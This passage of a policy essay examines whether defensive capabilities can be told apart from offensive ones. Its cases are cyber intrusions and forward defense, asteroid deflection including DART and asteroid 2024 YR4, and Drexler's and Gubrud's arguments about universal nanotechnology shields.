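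An attacker needs the same access. Sabotaging a well-protected system takes long preparation, because the intruder has to get in, study the system and stay hidden, sometimes for years. A state that may want to attack in a future crisis therefore has a reason to break in now. An intruder who came only to watch has already done much of this work and could often add destructive code later.

A state that finds an intruder in its networks has to guess whether the intrusion is defensive or offensive. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what Chinese officials would have thought if they had discovered the American operation. They would have seen a foreign military agency inside their army's computers, but not the evidence that it was there to protect American networks, which was in Maryland. Buchanan accepts that all states spy and that a hidden program is less provocative than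 a garrison. Stationing troops on a rival's soil would be an invasion even if they were there only to watch for an attack.

### Two limits of the argument

Maximum security may require intruding into other states' networks, but a government can get much of the benefit without doing so. Rebecca Slayton, reviewing Buchanan's book in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (2018), points out that by his own account most successful break-ins use known flaws that the victim could in principle have fixed. Some intelligence also comes from watching the internet's main lines, as Canada's signals intelligence agency did with more than 200 sensors around the world. Buchanan replies that few states have such access, so the others need intrusions more.

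Where an intruder is found is also evidence of its purpose. Suppose 20 of every 100 foreign intruders are preparing sabotage and 80 are spying. If saboteurs choose water and power companies 30 percent of the time and spies only 2 percent, then about 79 percent of the intruders in those companies are saboteurs. If saboteurs choose the foreign ministry's email 5 percent of the time and spies 30 percent, only 4 percent of the intruders there are saboteurs.

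American agencies concluded in 2024 that the hackers behind Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, were preparing to disrupt services, partly because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying. A commentary in The Cipher Brief (2026) calls the campaign preparation of the battlefield. The ambiguity that worries Buchanan is greatest in military networks, which both spies and saboteurs have reason to enter. Even a state that is preparing for sabotage may not be greedy, since a frightened state might also want the ability to retaliate.

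### Staying at home and defending forward

In its September 2018 cyber strategy, the Department of Defense (2018) said it would "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when that activity fell below the level of armed conflict. The strategy also promised to strengthen American networks, pay outsiders for finding flaws in them, and prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or war. A foreign government reading the strategy had no way to tell which of these aims a particular intrusion served.

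| Measure | Where it works | What else it lets the owner do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws, keeping backups | Owner's network | Nothing to the rival directly |
| Monitoring for intruders | Owner's network | Nothing to the rival directly |
| Watching the internet's main lines | Owner's territory and abroad | Spy |
| Entering hackers' computers to learn their methods | Rival's network | Spy, prepare an attack |
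| Disabling hackers' servers | Rival's network or a third country's | Disrupt other systems |

By Jervis's test, which is whether a weapon can reach into the other side's territory, the first two measures are defensive and the last two are not. The test is less clear when a rival's hackers work through hijacked machines in a neutral country, because an American team that shuts those machines down has entered the neutral country's territory rather than the rival's.

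Publishing a fix for a software flaw makes rival states safer too, because they use much of the same commercial software. This is the reverse of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Fixes can still help an aggressor, since a state with secure networks has less to fear from retaliatory cyberattacks.

Buchanan therefore recommends that states reveal flaws they discover, to signal that they are not planning an attack. A state that reveals a flaw gives up a means of attack, which a state planning to attack would be reluctant to do. But rivals cannot see how many flaws it has kept secret. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then published stolen NSA code for exploiting it, and in May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used that code in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British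 hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many victims had not installed it.

American policy has moved further toward operating abroad. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) reported a significant number of operations under the policy since 2018. In March 2026 the White House (2026) called for defeating adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds, however, that each part of the plan mirrors earlier policy. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), Erica Lonergan sees a growing consensus that the United States should worry less about escalation.

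In August the government allowed vetted American companies to carry out approved operations against foreign criminal groups, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). Criminal hackers and state hackers are not always different people. Some Chinese hackers have worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening, so Beijing might take a company's operation against a gang for an American attack on its own staff.

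In *The Implications of Defending Forward in the New Pentagon Cyber Strategy*, Buchanan wrote that telling defending forward from attacking forward is probably even harder than telling spying from attack. American officials themselves infer intent from foreign intrusions. U.S. Cyber Command told Congress in its 2026 statement that adversaries probe American systems "with the intent to hold our economic and national institutions at-risk". Volt Typhoon suggests that this inference is sometimes right, but a Chinese or Russian officer could say the same about defending forward.

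Other governments have also become more open about their operations. In November the general who commands Britain's cyber forces confirmed that they were conducting offensive operations, and said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea should expect consequences for theirs. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Newsweek that American displays of cyber power had only emboldened those states to match it (*The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, 2026). But they may have wanted such forces anyway, just as Russia and China may have wanted their new missiles anyway.

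### Why cyber operations have not started a war

Many scholars doubt that intrusions lead to war, partly because their effects are often small and temporary. A company can restore its files from a backup, while a bombed bridge takes months to rebuild. There are exceptions, such as Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but it took two capable states years of work. Slayton's study found that Stuxnet probably favored the defense.

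Jon Lindsay, another reviewer of Buchanan's book, argues that cyber operations may help states avoid war by letting them compete in secret. During the Cold War, the two sides spied on each other aggressively, and each learned what the other cared about. Intruders also have a reason to avoid sabotage, because it usually reveals their access and ends the spying. Lindsay adds that if a state discovers its networks are badly penetrated, it may prefer concessions to a war it now expects to lose.

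The empirical studies mostly support the doubters. Jacquelyn Schneider examined six war games played by American officials and officers between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, the players launched cyber attacks only after conventional strikes had begun. They thought cyber attacks were too provocative early in a crisis and less useful than conventional weapons later. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

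Data on real operations support the same conclusion. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen studied 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that few led the victim to respond in kind. They also found that the operations seldom forced a rival to change its behavior, and argued on that basis against a more offensive American policy. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyber attacks with 26,289 military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found that the cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting.

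Buchanan agreed in 2018 that no state had ever answered a cyber attack with a military strike. If that was true of all 272 operations, the chance of a strike per operation could still be as high as 1.1 percent, because a risk of that size would produce no strikes in 272 operations about one time in twenty. At that rate, a year with a hundred operations would have a two-in-three chance of at least one strike. The true rate is probably much lower, but 272 operations are too few to establish that. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

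These studies also barely cover the case that worries Buchanan most, in which a state finds an intruder in a vital network during a crisis. In early 1998, while the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. A nuclear power that found foreign code in its missile warning system would have a stronger reason for alarm, because an attacker might disable that system before launching a first strike.

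### Machines that find flaws

Artificial intelligence has made it much faster to find software flaws, a step that both repair and attack require. In August 2025 the finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used automated systems to search widely used software. They found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. An attacker would have needed only to find the flaws, and the 11 planted flaws left unrepaired would have been the most useful.

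Attackers and defenders were both already using such systems in 2025. Google used intelligence about hackers' plans and an AI program to find a flaw in a widely used database before the hackers could exploit it. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, warns that tools built for defenders can also speed up attacks, and leaves open which side will gain more.

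Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks it is "probably not so useful" to ask which side the overall balance favors, and would rather ask how technology and policy can move it toward defense. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender, and took 48 propositions about its character from a paper that Jervis co-wrote. He identified 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict, some helping attackers and some helping defenders. Even published estimates of the cost of attacking differ by a factor of a million.

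One overall answer would mislead, because an intruder's odds depend on whether any victim will do. Suppose an intruder must get through five layers of protection and has an even chance at each. A spy who wants a particular network succeeds about 3 percent of the time, while a criminal who will take any victim and tries 100 networks has a 96 percent chance of getting into at least one.

| Chance of passing each layer | Spy with one target | Criminal with 100 targets |
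|---|---|---|
| 50% (before AI) | 3% | 96% |
| 80% (AI helps the attacker) | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% (AI helps the defender) | 0.03% | 3% |

AI that helps attackers helps the spy a great deal but the criminal hardly at all, because the criminal was likely to succeed anyway. AI that helps defenders affects the criminal more than the spy. A government worried about sabotage of a single command network and another worried about attacks on hospitals could therefore both be right while disagreeing about whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

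Owning such a system reveals little about a state's aims. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that whether AI serves attack or defense depends mainly on how people develop, deploy and control it. Defense One reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all the models". A greedy state and a security-seeking one would both want that access. Rivals can learn more from whether a government publishes fixes for the flaws it finds, though they cannot count the flaws it keeps secret.

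AI could also weaken the first step of Buchanan's argument. A defender who can use AI to find and fix nearly every flaw in its own networks has less need to enter a rival's networks to learn which flaw the rival plans to exploit. But many power stations and water plants run old software that its makers no longer support, and operators cannot easily shut these plants down for repairs. Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

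## Asteroid deflection as a test case

A missile shield can worry a rival because it might block the rival's retaliation. Asteroids, by contrast, are a natural threat, and a large one would endanger every country. If states still distrust a defense against asteroids, they must distrust the equipment or whoever controls it.

To deflect an asteroid, a spacecraft changes its speed slightly, years ahead, so that it crosses Earth's path a little early or late. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give a rule of thumb for the push that moves the point where the asteroid passes Earth by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometers:

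change in speed = 3.5 centimeters per second ÷ years of lead time.

With ten years to spare, a change of 3.5 millimeters per second is enough. The asteroid itself moves at tens of kilometers per second.

### The deflection dilemma

Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox warned in *Islands in Space* (1964) that people who learned to move asteroids could use them as weapons. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro gave the best-known version of the argument in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They argued that any method of pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one toward it, and that this might be the greater danger.

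They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometers wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. But they put the odds against finding one on course to hit Earth in the 21st century at 5,000 to 1. Such impacts happen roughly once every 500,000 years, so the average toll came to about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with 3 million from smoking at the time.

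Opportunities for misuse would come much more often. Of the 100 or so known asteroids up to a kilometer wide, about one a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. Nuclear explosions totaling only about 60 megatons could make one of them, 1991 OA, hit Earth in 2070. Sagan and Ostro estimated that about 2,000 such asteroids existed, so a full survey would reveal some 20 opportunities a century.

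Odds of 5,000 to 1 over a century are about 1 in 500,000 per year. If the yearly chance that someone would cause a comparable impact, on purpose or by mistake, is higher, the ability to deflect asteroids does more harm than good. Sagan and Ostro thought it probably was higher, and pointed out that men like Hitler and Stalin had run modern industrial states. Their conclusion is plausible because the threshold is so low, but nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to confirm it.

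Sagan and Ostro recommended searching for asteroids but not building the means to deflect them until a survey found one on a collision course. Waiting would add almost no danger from large asteroids, because the warning would probably come decades ahead. Comets from the outer solar system were an exception, since there might be only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought a defense against these comets was unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable risks.

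Astronomers have since done most of the searching. In 1994 they knew of about 200 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, puts the number of known near-Earth asteroids at 43,227. According to Byers and Boley, astronomers have found well above 90 percent of those wider than a kilometer. An attacker could now look for a suitable asteroid in a public catalog, but other governments could use the same catalog to notice that an asteroid had changed course.

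### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

The fullest reply to Sagan and Ostro is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. It argues that an asteroid large enough to matter would kill friends as well as enemies, would take months or years to arrive, and would be hard to hide. Because of the delay, threatening a strike would also be a poor way to win a current dispute. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that asteroid weapons might be "of only academic interest" to states with nuclear arsenals.

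The shortage of suitable asteroids applies mainly to large ones. The RAND researchers thought an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find small asteroids able to do as much damage as nuclear weapons with yields from tens of kilotons to many megatons. But the attack itself would take months, while a missile can do the same damage in half an hour.

Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because a defender can push harder than necessary. Suppose an asteroid is due to pass Earth at the distance of the Moon, about 60 Earth radii. With ten years' lead time, and ignoring Earth's gravity, sending it into the center of Earth would take a push of 21 centimeters per second. An error of more than 3.5 millimeters per second, less than 2 percent of the push, would make it miss. Hitting a chosen country 1,000 kilometers across would require accuracy of about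 a tenth of a percent.

Sagan and Ostro wrote that diverting an asteroid into Earth was harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. Diverting the asteroid in this example takes 60 times the push needed to move it by one Earth radius, so their claim holds only for asteroids that would pass much closer. However, they advised defenders to "herd" an asteroid with a series of small explosions and measure its orbit after each one. An attacker could use the same method to correct the asteroid's course toward Earth.

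| Obstacle for an attacker | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Few large asteroids pass close enough | Routine movement of asteroids, for example by mining companies |
| Aim is poor | Better measurement and repeated corrections |
| Other states can see the attempt | Secrecy about orbits, or explosions hidden behind the asteroid |
| The impact would harm the attacker too | Settlements away from Earth |
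| Asteroids are slow | Very little; even one moving at 240,000 miles per hour would take 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars |
| Defenders can push the asteroid away again | A lack of warning or of deflection craft |
| Nuclear powers have better weapons | Probably nothing, since future states would have better weapons still |

The first four obstacles depend on present conditions. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that asteroid attacks would become more plausible after people settled other worlds, because a colony on Mars could strike Earth without suffering the consequences. Founders Pledge accepts this but expects such a colony to prefer faster and more precise weapons.

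Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait would make it harder for defenders to push the asteroid away again. If no state builds deflection craft in advance, an attacker who develops them secretly will face defenders who have none. Sagan and Ostro considered spreading the technology among many countries so that each could undo another's misuse, but called this "wildly unrealistic".

None of this would deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, though Founders Pledge argues that such a person would find biological weapons much cheaper. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, another version of the same analysis, raises the possibility that a group could try to hijack somebody else's deflection mission. But a spacecraft designed to push an asteroid off one path might not be able to steer it onto a target as small as Earth.

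### What DART showed

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft of about 500 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 meters wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. In March 2026 NASA reported that the crash had also changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a meter per second. Debris flying off Dimorphos had roughly doubled the force of the impact.

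By Byers and Boley's rule, a change that small would take about 3,000 years to move the pair's path by one Earth radius. DART showed that a spacecraft can measurably move an asteroid, but it did not produce a usable weapon. NASA had also chosen an asteroid pair that the mission could not have put on course for Earth. Governments that want to test deflection without alarming others could adopt a rule of using only such targets.

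Tests help an attacker somewhat, because knowing how an asteroid responds to a collision improves aim. The European spacecraft Hera reached Didymos last month, and its first images show that DART left a crater across the full width of one face of Dimorphos while other regions look unchanged. Engineers need such results to predict the effect of the next push, whether they want to steer an asteroid away from Earth or toward it.

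### The means of deflection as a weapon

The equipment for deflecting asteroids is a more immediate worry than the asteroids themselves. A spacecraft built to ram an asteroid resembles a weapon for ramming satellites, and a laser that can vaporize rock can also damage satellites. Nuclear explosives are the most worrying, but they may be the only practical way to deflect an asteroid that is large or detected late.

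*Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense*, by Osburg, Blanc and colleagues, summarizes a November 2020 panel discussion. NASA engineer Brent Barbee explained that a one-megaton device weighing about 550 kilograms could change the speed of an asteroid 560 meters wide by 6.5 to 16.5 centimeters per second. Ramming a similar asteroid hard enough to change its speed by 6.7 centimeters per second would take more than 600,000 kilograms of spacecraft.

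Alexis Blanc, a political scientist at RAND, warned that putting a nuclear deflection device in space, especially when no asteroid threatened Earth, could create "an intense security dilemma". Data from tests could improve missile defenses and anti-satellite weapons. A device designed to focus its energy on an asteroid could lead to weapons for destroying buried command posts and missiles, which would make a first strike more attractive. Other states could also use planetary defense as an excuse to start their own nuclear programs. These dangers would exist even if the device could never make an asteroid hit Earth.

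Barbee's analysis suggests that asteroid defense can avoid the most provocative step, keeping nuclear devices ready in space. He found no sign that this would improve a mission, and it would probably make flights longer and reduce the mass they could deliver. Glaser distinguishes between the forces a state needs and those it does not. Asteroid defense does not need warheads in orbit, so rivals would have good reason to ask why a state kept them there. Warheads that stay in existing stockpiles until astronomers find a threat add nothing to what rivals already face.

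Asteroid deflection may give nuclear powers a reason to keep their arsenals. In 2007 NASA told Congress that nuclear explosions near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear methods it had studied. Scientific American presented NASA's report as a counterargument to calls for a world free of nuclear weapons.

### What the treaties forbid

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in outer space, whatever their purpose, though China and France never joined it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans stationing nuclear weapons in outer space. A state might argue that a device launched straight at an asteroid is not "stationed" there, but exploding it would still break the 1963 ban.

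In *Enabling planetary defense* (June 2026), Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin look for ways to allow asteroid deflection within these rules. They suggest that the test ban may not cover deep space because it was meant to protect the human environment. This reading is strained, and they concede that the treaty's plain language supports the opposite one. They also propose that the UN Security Council could allow a one-time exception under criteria agreed beforehand, though any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

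One proposed thought experiment involves a nuclear explosive that could detonate only against an asteroid. Such a device would be a distinguishable defense in Jervis's sense. But rivals would have to inspect the inside of the bomb to confirm the restriction, and trust that the owner could not remove it or build another bomb without it.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In January 2025 these questions briefly became practical. A telescope in Chile had found an asteroid about 60 meters wide, 2024 YR4, that might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent on January 27, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which connects observatories around the world, sent the UN its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

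Further observations soon ruled out a collision with Earth but left a 4.3 percent chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* that the impact could throw up to 100,000 tonnes of lunar material into space. Satellites near Earth might then receive years' worth of small meteoroid impacts, perhaps up to a decade's, in a short time. The threat was still natural, but it no longer fell equally on all countries, because a few of them own most satellites.

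*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) examines possible missions to the asteroid. According to Futurism, the team considered breaking it up with nuclear devices and saw value in trying this "even if lunar impact is ruled out". Engineers would learn a great deal from such a test, but a rival would see a nuclear explosion in space with no threat to justify it, which is the situation Blanc had warned about.

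In February 2026 astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find asteroid 2024 YR4 again when no other telescope could see it, and their observations ruled out an impact with the Moon in 2032. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the observations reduced the uncertainty about the asteroid's path past the Moon by a factor of more than 30. NASA (2026) now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometers above the lunar surface. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, adds that it cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

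This outcome supports Sagan and Ostro's advice to keep looking before building anything. But their advice assumed decades of warning, and astronomers found 2024 YR4 eight years before it could have hit Earth. In 2019 they spotted another asteroid, 57 to 130 metres wide, one day before it passed Earth. Asteroids of this size can destroy a city but not a civilization. If a government waits for a confirmed threat from one, it may have time only to evacuate people. Non-nuclear spacecraft kept ready on the ground would shorten the delay, and would alarm rivals less than warheads in orbit.

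### Who would decide

Even a well-meant deflection can set states against each other. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits Earth but in a different place, so a mission to save one country may endanger another. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) discusses this as the "Real Deflection Dilemma", because it arises without any misuse. Early estimates for 2024 YR4 included India among the possible impact sites. India would have had good reason to want a say in any mission, and so would the next countries along the line of possible impact sites.

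No international body has the authority to make that decision. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which the American, European, Russian and Chinese space agencies take part, can recommend a mission, but national governments decide whether to fly it. During the scare over 2024 YR4, China's defense-industry agency reportedly advertised for experts to join a planetary defense team. Kendal and colleagues say the public saw "a plan to make a plan".

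Kendal and colleagues propose an agreement with some binding obligations, but they leave open who would join. International oversight would guard against military use of deflection systems, and both civilian and military officials would supervise technology that could serve as a weapon. Countries without rockets would be represented, and regions in an asteroid's path would have a right to ask for help. If many states formally commissioned a mission together, they might also share liability for any damage, though Kendal and colleagues admit that current legal norms probably do not support this.

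States have found it much easier to share the search for asteroids than to share control over deflection. Members of the warning network have to publish what they find, and American, Chinese and Russian institutions have all accepted this. A telescope can't move an asteroid, and every country benefits from early warning.

In a 2019 exercise, participants had eight years to stop a fictional asteroid heading for Denver. Space agencies from several countries sent six spacecraft to ram it. Three reached the asteroid and diverted most of it, but a 60-metre fragment broke off and headed for New York. A nuclear device might have destroyed the fragment, but the participants disagreed about sending one as a backup and did not settle the dispute in time to launch it.

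## Can a shield that acts anywhere be purely defensive?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a defense against dangers that could start anywhere and spread within days, unlike an asteroid, whose path astronomers can calculate years ahead. He expected engineers to build assemblers, molecular machines that put atoms together to order. Some assemblers would be replicators, able to copy themselves, and he warned that a single speck of the wrong kind could destroy all life. Nobody has built such a machine, but a defense against it would have to work everywhere. Strategists now worry that advanced AI could give one state a shield with a similar reach.

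### How active shields would work

Drexler called his defense an active shield to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which he thought could never withstand large-scale, organized malice. Tiny machines would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs. To develop the shield, engineers would invent both threats and shields and test them against each other inside sealed laboratories. Each laboratory would have a work space no wider than a human hair, and a charge would burn its contents if anyone broke in. Engineers would then test the most promising shields in Earthlike environments in space.

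He thought the defenders would win because living things have fought off molecular invaders for a billion years, and because defenders have prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles. His shields also "need not sit idle while dangerous weapons are amassed", just as the immune system does not wait while bacteria multiply. A rival would notice this, because stopping a weapons buildup means acting inside the territory of the country where it is happening.

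Drexler also assumed that whoever built the shield would be far ahead of everyone else. He called the first power to develop assemblers the leading force, and expected it to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time and probably use that advantage to keep opponents from catching up. Like a police force, the shield would then have to stop only what attackers could gather in secret, not the resources of half a continent. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, they could put a million years of design work into the shield in one year.

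### Why Drexler thought shields could be defensive only

Drexler accepted that defense had always required weapons that could also attack. Walls stop invaders only when soldiers man them, and soldiers can march into other countries. The space-based missile defenses of his day had the same problem, because they could destroy an opponent's defenses or keep the opponent out of space. But he thought automation had made possible a system that fires according to a fixed rule instead of on someone's orders.

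His example was a group of satellites that would fire only at a massive missile launch, such as a thousand at once. They could not blockade space, because a single rocket would not trigger them. Their builders could make them unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command them from day to day. He compared them to a sea or a mountain range, which protects the countries on both sides of it.

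The rule about massive launches is more valuable than this comparison suggests. An ordinary missile shield is dangerous because it stops a few retaliating warheads much better than it stops a first strike. A shield that ignored small launches would do the opposite. If it fired only at flights of 300 missiles or more, a first strike of 1,000 would have to get through it, but a victim with only 100 missiles left could launch them all without interference. The attacker could stay under the threshold by sending 250 missiles at a time, but the victim could launch its own after the first wave. However, if someone secretly lowered the threshold to ten, the same satellites would protect the attacker from retaliation.

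To reassure rivals, Drexler proposed letting them inspect important designs, components and production steps. He wrote that "the essence of an active shield lies in what it cannot do". He distinguished between knowing what a device cannot do, what it can do, what it is and how to make it. Someone who picks up a cordless telephone can tell that it cannot fly or shoot bullets, even if they don't know what it is or how to build one. Rivals would mainly need to know what the shield could and could not do, so its builders could keep most of their technology secret.

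The satellites and the replicator hunters have the same name, but a rival would have good reason to treat them differently. The satellites act only in space, and only after an event that everyone can see. The replicator hunters would have to search for hidden dangers, recognize designs that nobody had seen before and act early. The satellites are predictable because they follow a fixed rule, but hunters that followed one would be easy to evade.

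### Gubrud's warning about races and pre-emption

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, also took assemblers seriously but thought they would make a stable peace between armed rivals impossible. If replicators can copy themselves in fifteen minutes, a state that starts an arms build-up one hour after its rival is four doublings behind, so it is outnumbered 16 to 1 until its rival begins to run out of materials. Every state would therefore want to start first, and a state with a temporary lead would be tempted to attack before losing it.

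He thought defenses would add to the danger. Self-copying machines could dig shelters for a whole population within days and build interceptors in almost any number. If a state also had weapons for destroying its rival's missiles, it might think it could win a nuclear war. Shelters could add to the danger even if a country without nuclear weapons built them first. He suggested that Japan might feel free to protect its people this way, and that nuclear powers might then be unable to resist doing the same.

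Gubrud also imagined machines the size of tiny insects that could slip into a rival's territory, spy on its weapons and disable them on command. States usually tolerate spying, but finding these machines might be a country's last warning before it lost its deterrent. A shield that searched the world for dangerous replicators would need to put similar machines in the same places. A country that found them would face the problem Buchanan describes in computer networks, where a defensive intrusion looks like preparation for an attack.

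The two authors disagreed about whether one state would get far ahead. Gubrud expected several states to develop the technology at about the same time, and doubted that any would gain enough of a lead to disarm the rest. But he thought the fear of such a lead was the main reason to expect an arms race. He added that advanced AI could create the same problem without assemblers, because a fully automated arms industry can build more of itself.

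Drexler warned that if the democracies worked on assemblers in secret, the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. He therefore wanted the democracies to be as open as possible, invite Soviet participation and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. It is hard to see how a leading force could do this and also keep opponents from catching up. In his notes, Drexler conceded that merely controlling a hostile country's research laboratories would take about as much coercion as conquering the country.

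### The argument in five premises

The argument that rivals could never see a universal shield as purely defensive has five premises:

1. A purely defensive system cannot act inside other states' territory.
2. This shield can act anywhere.
3. Its controller decides what counts as a threat and can change the list.
4. Rivals cannot verify the list or bind future controllers.
5. The controller could add the rivals' own deterrents to the list.

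The first two premises are enough to show that the shield fails Jervis's test, under which a purely defensive weapon cannot reach into enemy territory. Failing that test does not by itself make the shield dangerous, and the other three premises explain why a rival should fear it. More limited shields lack some of the features described in the premises, so they help to show which features matter.

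| | Vaccines and filters used at home | Interceptors that act only on what crosses the border | Machines that can destroy only one kind of target | General shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act inside a rival's territory? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the controller change its targets? | Only with a new product | Often, with new software | Only by rebuilding it | Yes |
| Can a rival check its limits? | Mostly | In part | Mostly, by testing samples | Hardly at all |
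| What does it do to nuclear retaliation? | Little or nothing | Can block it | Nothing, unless missiles are the target | Can block it or destroy missiles before launch |

### Reach and the British navy

The first premise is false as stated. Some bacterial enzymes cut DNA only at a particular sequence. Suppose engineers used the same principle to build a machine that could break down one artificial replicator and nothing else. It could cross a border and destroy the replicator there without being able to harm a soldier or a missile. The neighbor might resent the intrusion but could defend itself as well as before. A shield threatens the neighbor's defense only if it can reach and damage something the neighbor needs. For an army, the ability to enter a country's territory is a good proxy for this, because an army that can enter a country can damage nearly everything in it.

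The British navy's task of guarding trade everywhere was defensive, but it also let the fleet threaten every coast. Jervis notes that France had complained about this some fifty years before Germany did. That two very different rivals made the same complaint suggests it arose more from the navy's reach than from anything peculiar to German ambitions.

But the navy could not sail to Berlin, and microscopic machines that drift through air and water would have no such limit. The comparison with the immune system is misleading because an immune system acts only inside its own body.

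Designers could limit a shield's reach. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes replicators that need an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature, or that work only while they receive broadcast instructions. These methods are meant to stop machines from replicating out of control, but they could also confine a shield to its owner's territory. To use the shield abroad, the owner would have to ship the vitamin or set up transmitters there, which neighbors might notice in time to respond.

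A shield that acts only on what crosses the border would satisfy Jervis's test, but it could not stop weapons from piling up abroad, a task Drexler thought important. It could still block nuclear retaliation, because a retaliating missile has to cross the border too. Limiting a shield's reach would therefore reassure a nuclear rival less than it would reassure neighbors who fear invasion or sabotage.

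### Metternich and the list of threats

A machine that can destroy only one kind of replicator has its target fixed by its design. Drexler's shields had to do much more, because they had to cope with everything that intelligent enemies could design. Their controller would have to either update them for each new threat or build them to defeat every possible threat from the start. A controller that can add a new replicator to the shields' targets may also be able to add a rival's submarines. If the shields can already defeat everything dangerous, the submarines are at risk from the first day. Permanently limiting the shields to a narrow set of targets would reassure rivals, but it would also show attackers which weapons the shields couldn't stop.

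Even an honest controller would be under pressure to look inside other countries. Jervis quotes the historian Paul Schroeder's summary of how Metternich used a rule against interference to justify supervising the Italian states. Metternich argued that every state is sovereign at home, so no state may interfere in another's affairs. But a false step at home may disturb a neighbor's peace, and this disturbance is itself a kind of interference. Every great power therefore has a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states, "in the name of the sacred right of independence". Under this argument, the great power decides which steps are false.

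The controller of a universal shield could likewise argue that a country's research is its own business, but that a laboratory accident there could release a replicator that threatens everyone. This is a better argument than Metternich's, because a replicator might spread around the world before anyone abroad could respond. Britain could safely reject Metternich's doctrine and wait, but no country could safely wait if the replicator were fast enough. The case for intrusion therefore gets stronger as the threat gets more dangerous.

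The list might also grow without any plan to expand it. Jervis observes that as a state gains power, it usually takes on more commitments and then needs still more power to meet them. If a controller could remove almost any danger, its allies would ask it to remove the ones they face, and some of those would be other states' weapons.

### Checking the list

Inspectors can check physical limits much more easily than limits set by software or orders. They can test random samples of a vaccine, or of a machine that fits only one target. The plastic box in Drexler's example is easy to judge because it has no wings and no barrel. But inspectors who confirmed that his satellites ignored small launches could not be sure the satellites would still ignore them the next day. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for a general shield, whose limits would have to be mostly in its software.

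Drexler himself made a similar point when he explained why the world could not simply ban dangerous research. He argued that ordinary verification would fail because replicators are microscopic and AI software is intangible. Inspecting a declared shield is easier than finding a secret laboratory. But rivals would also have to search the country to know that the owner had no second, undeclared shield with fewer limits.

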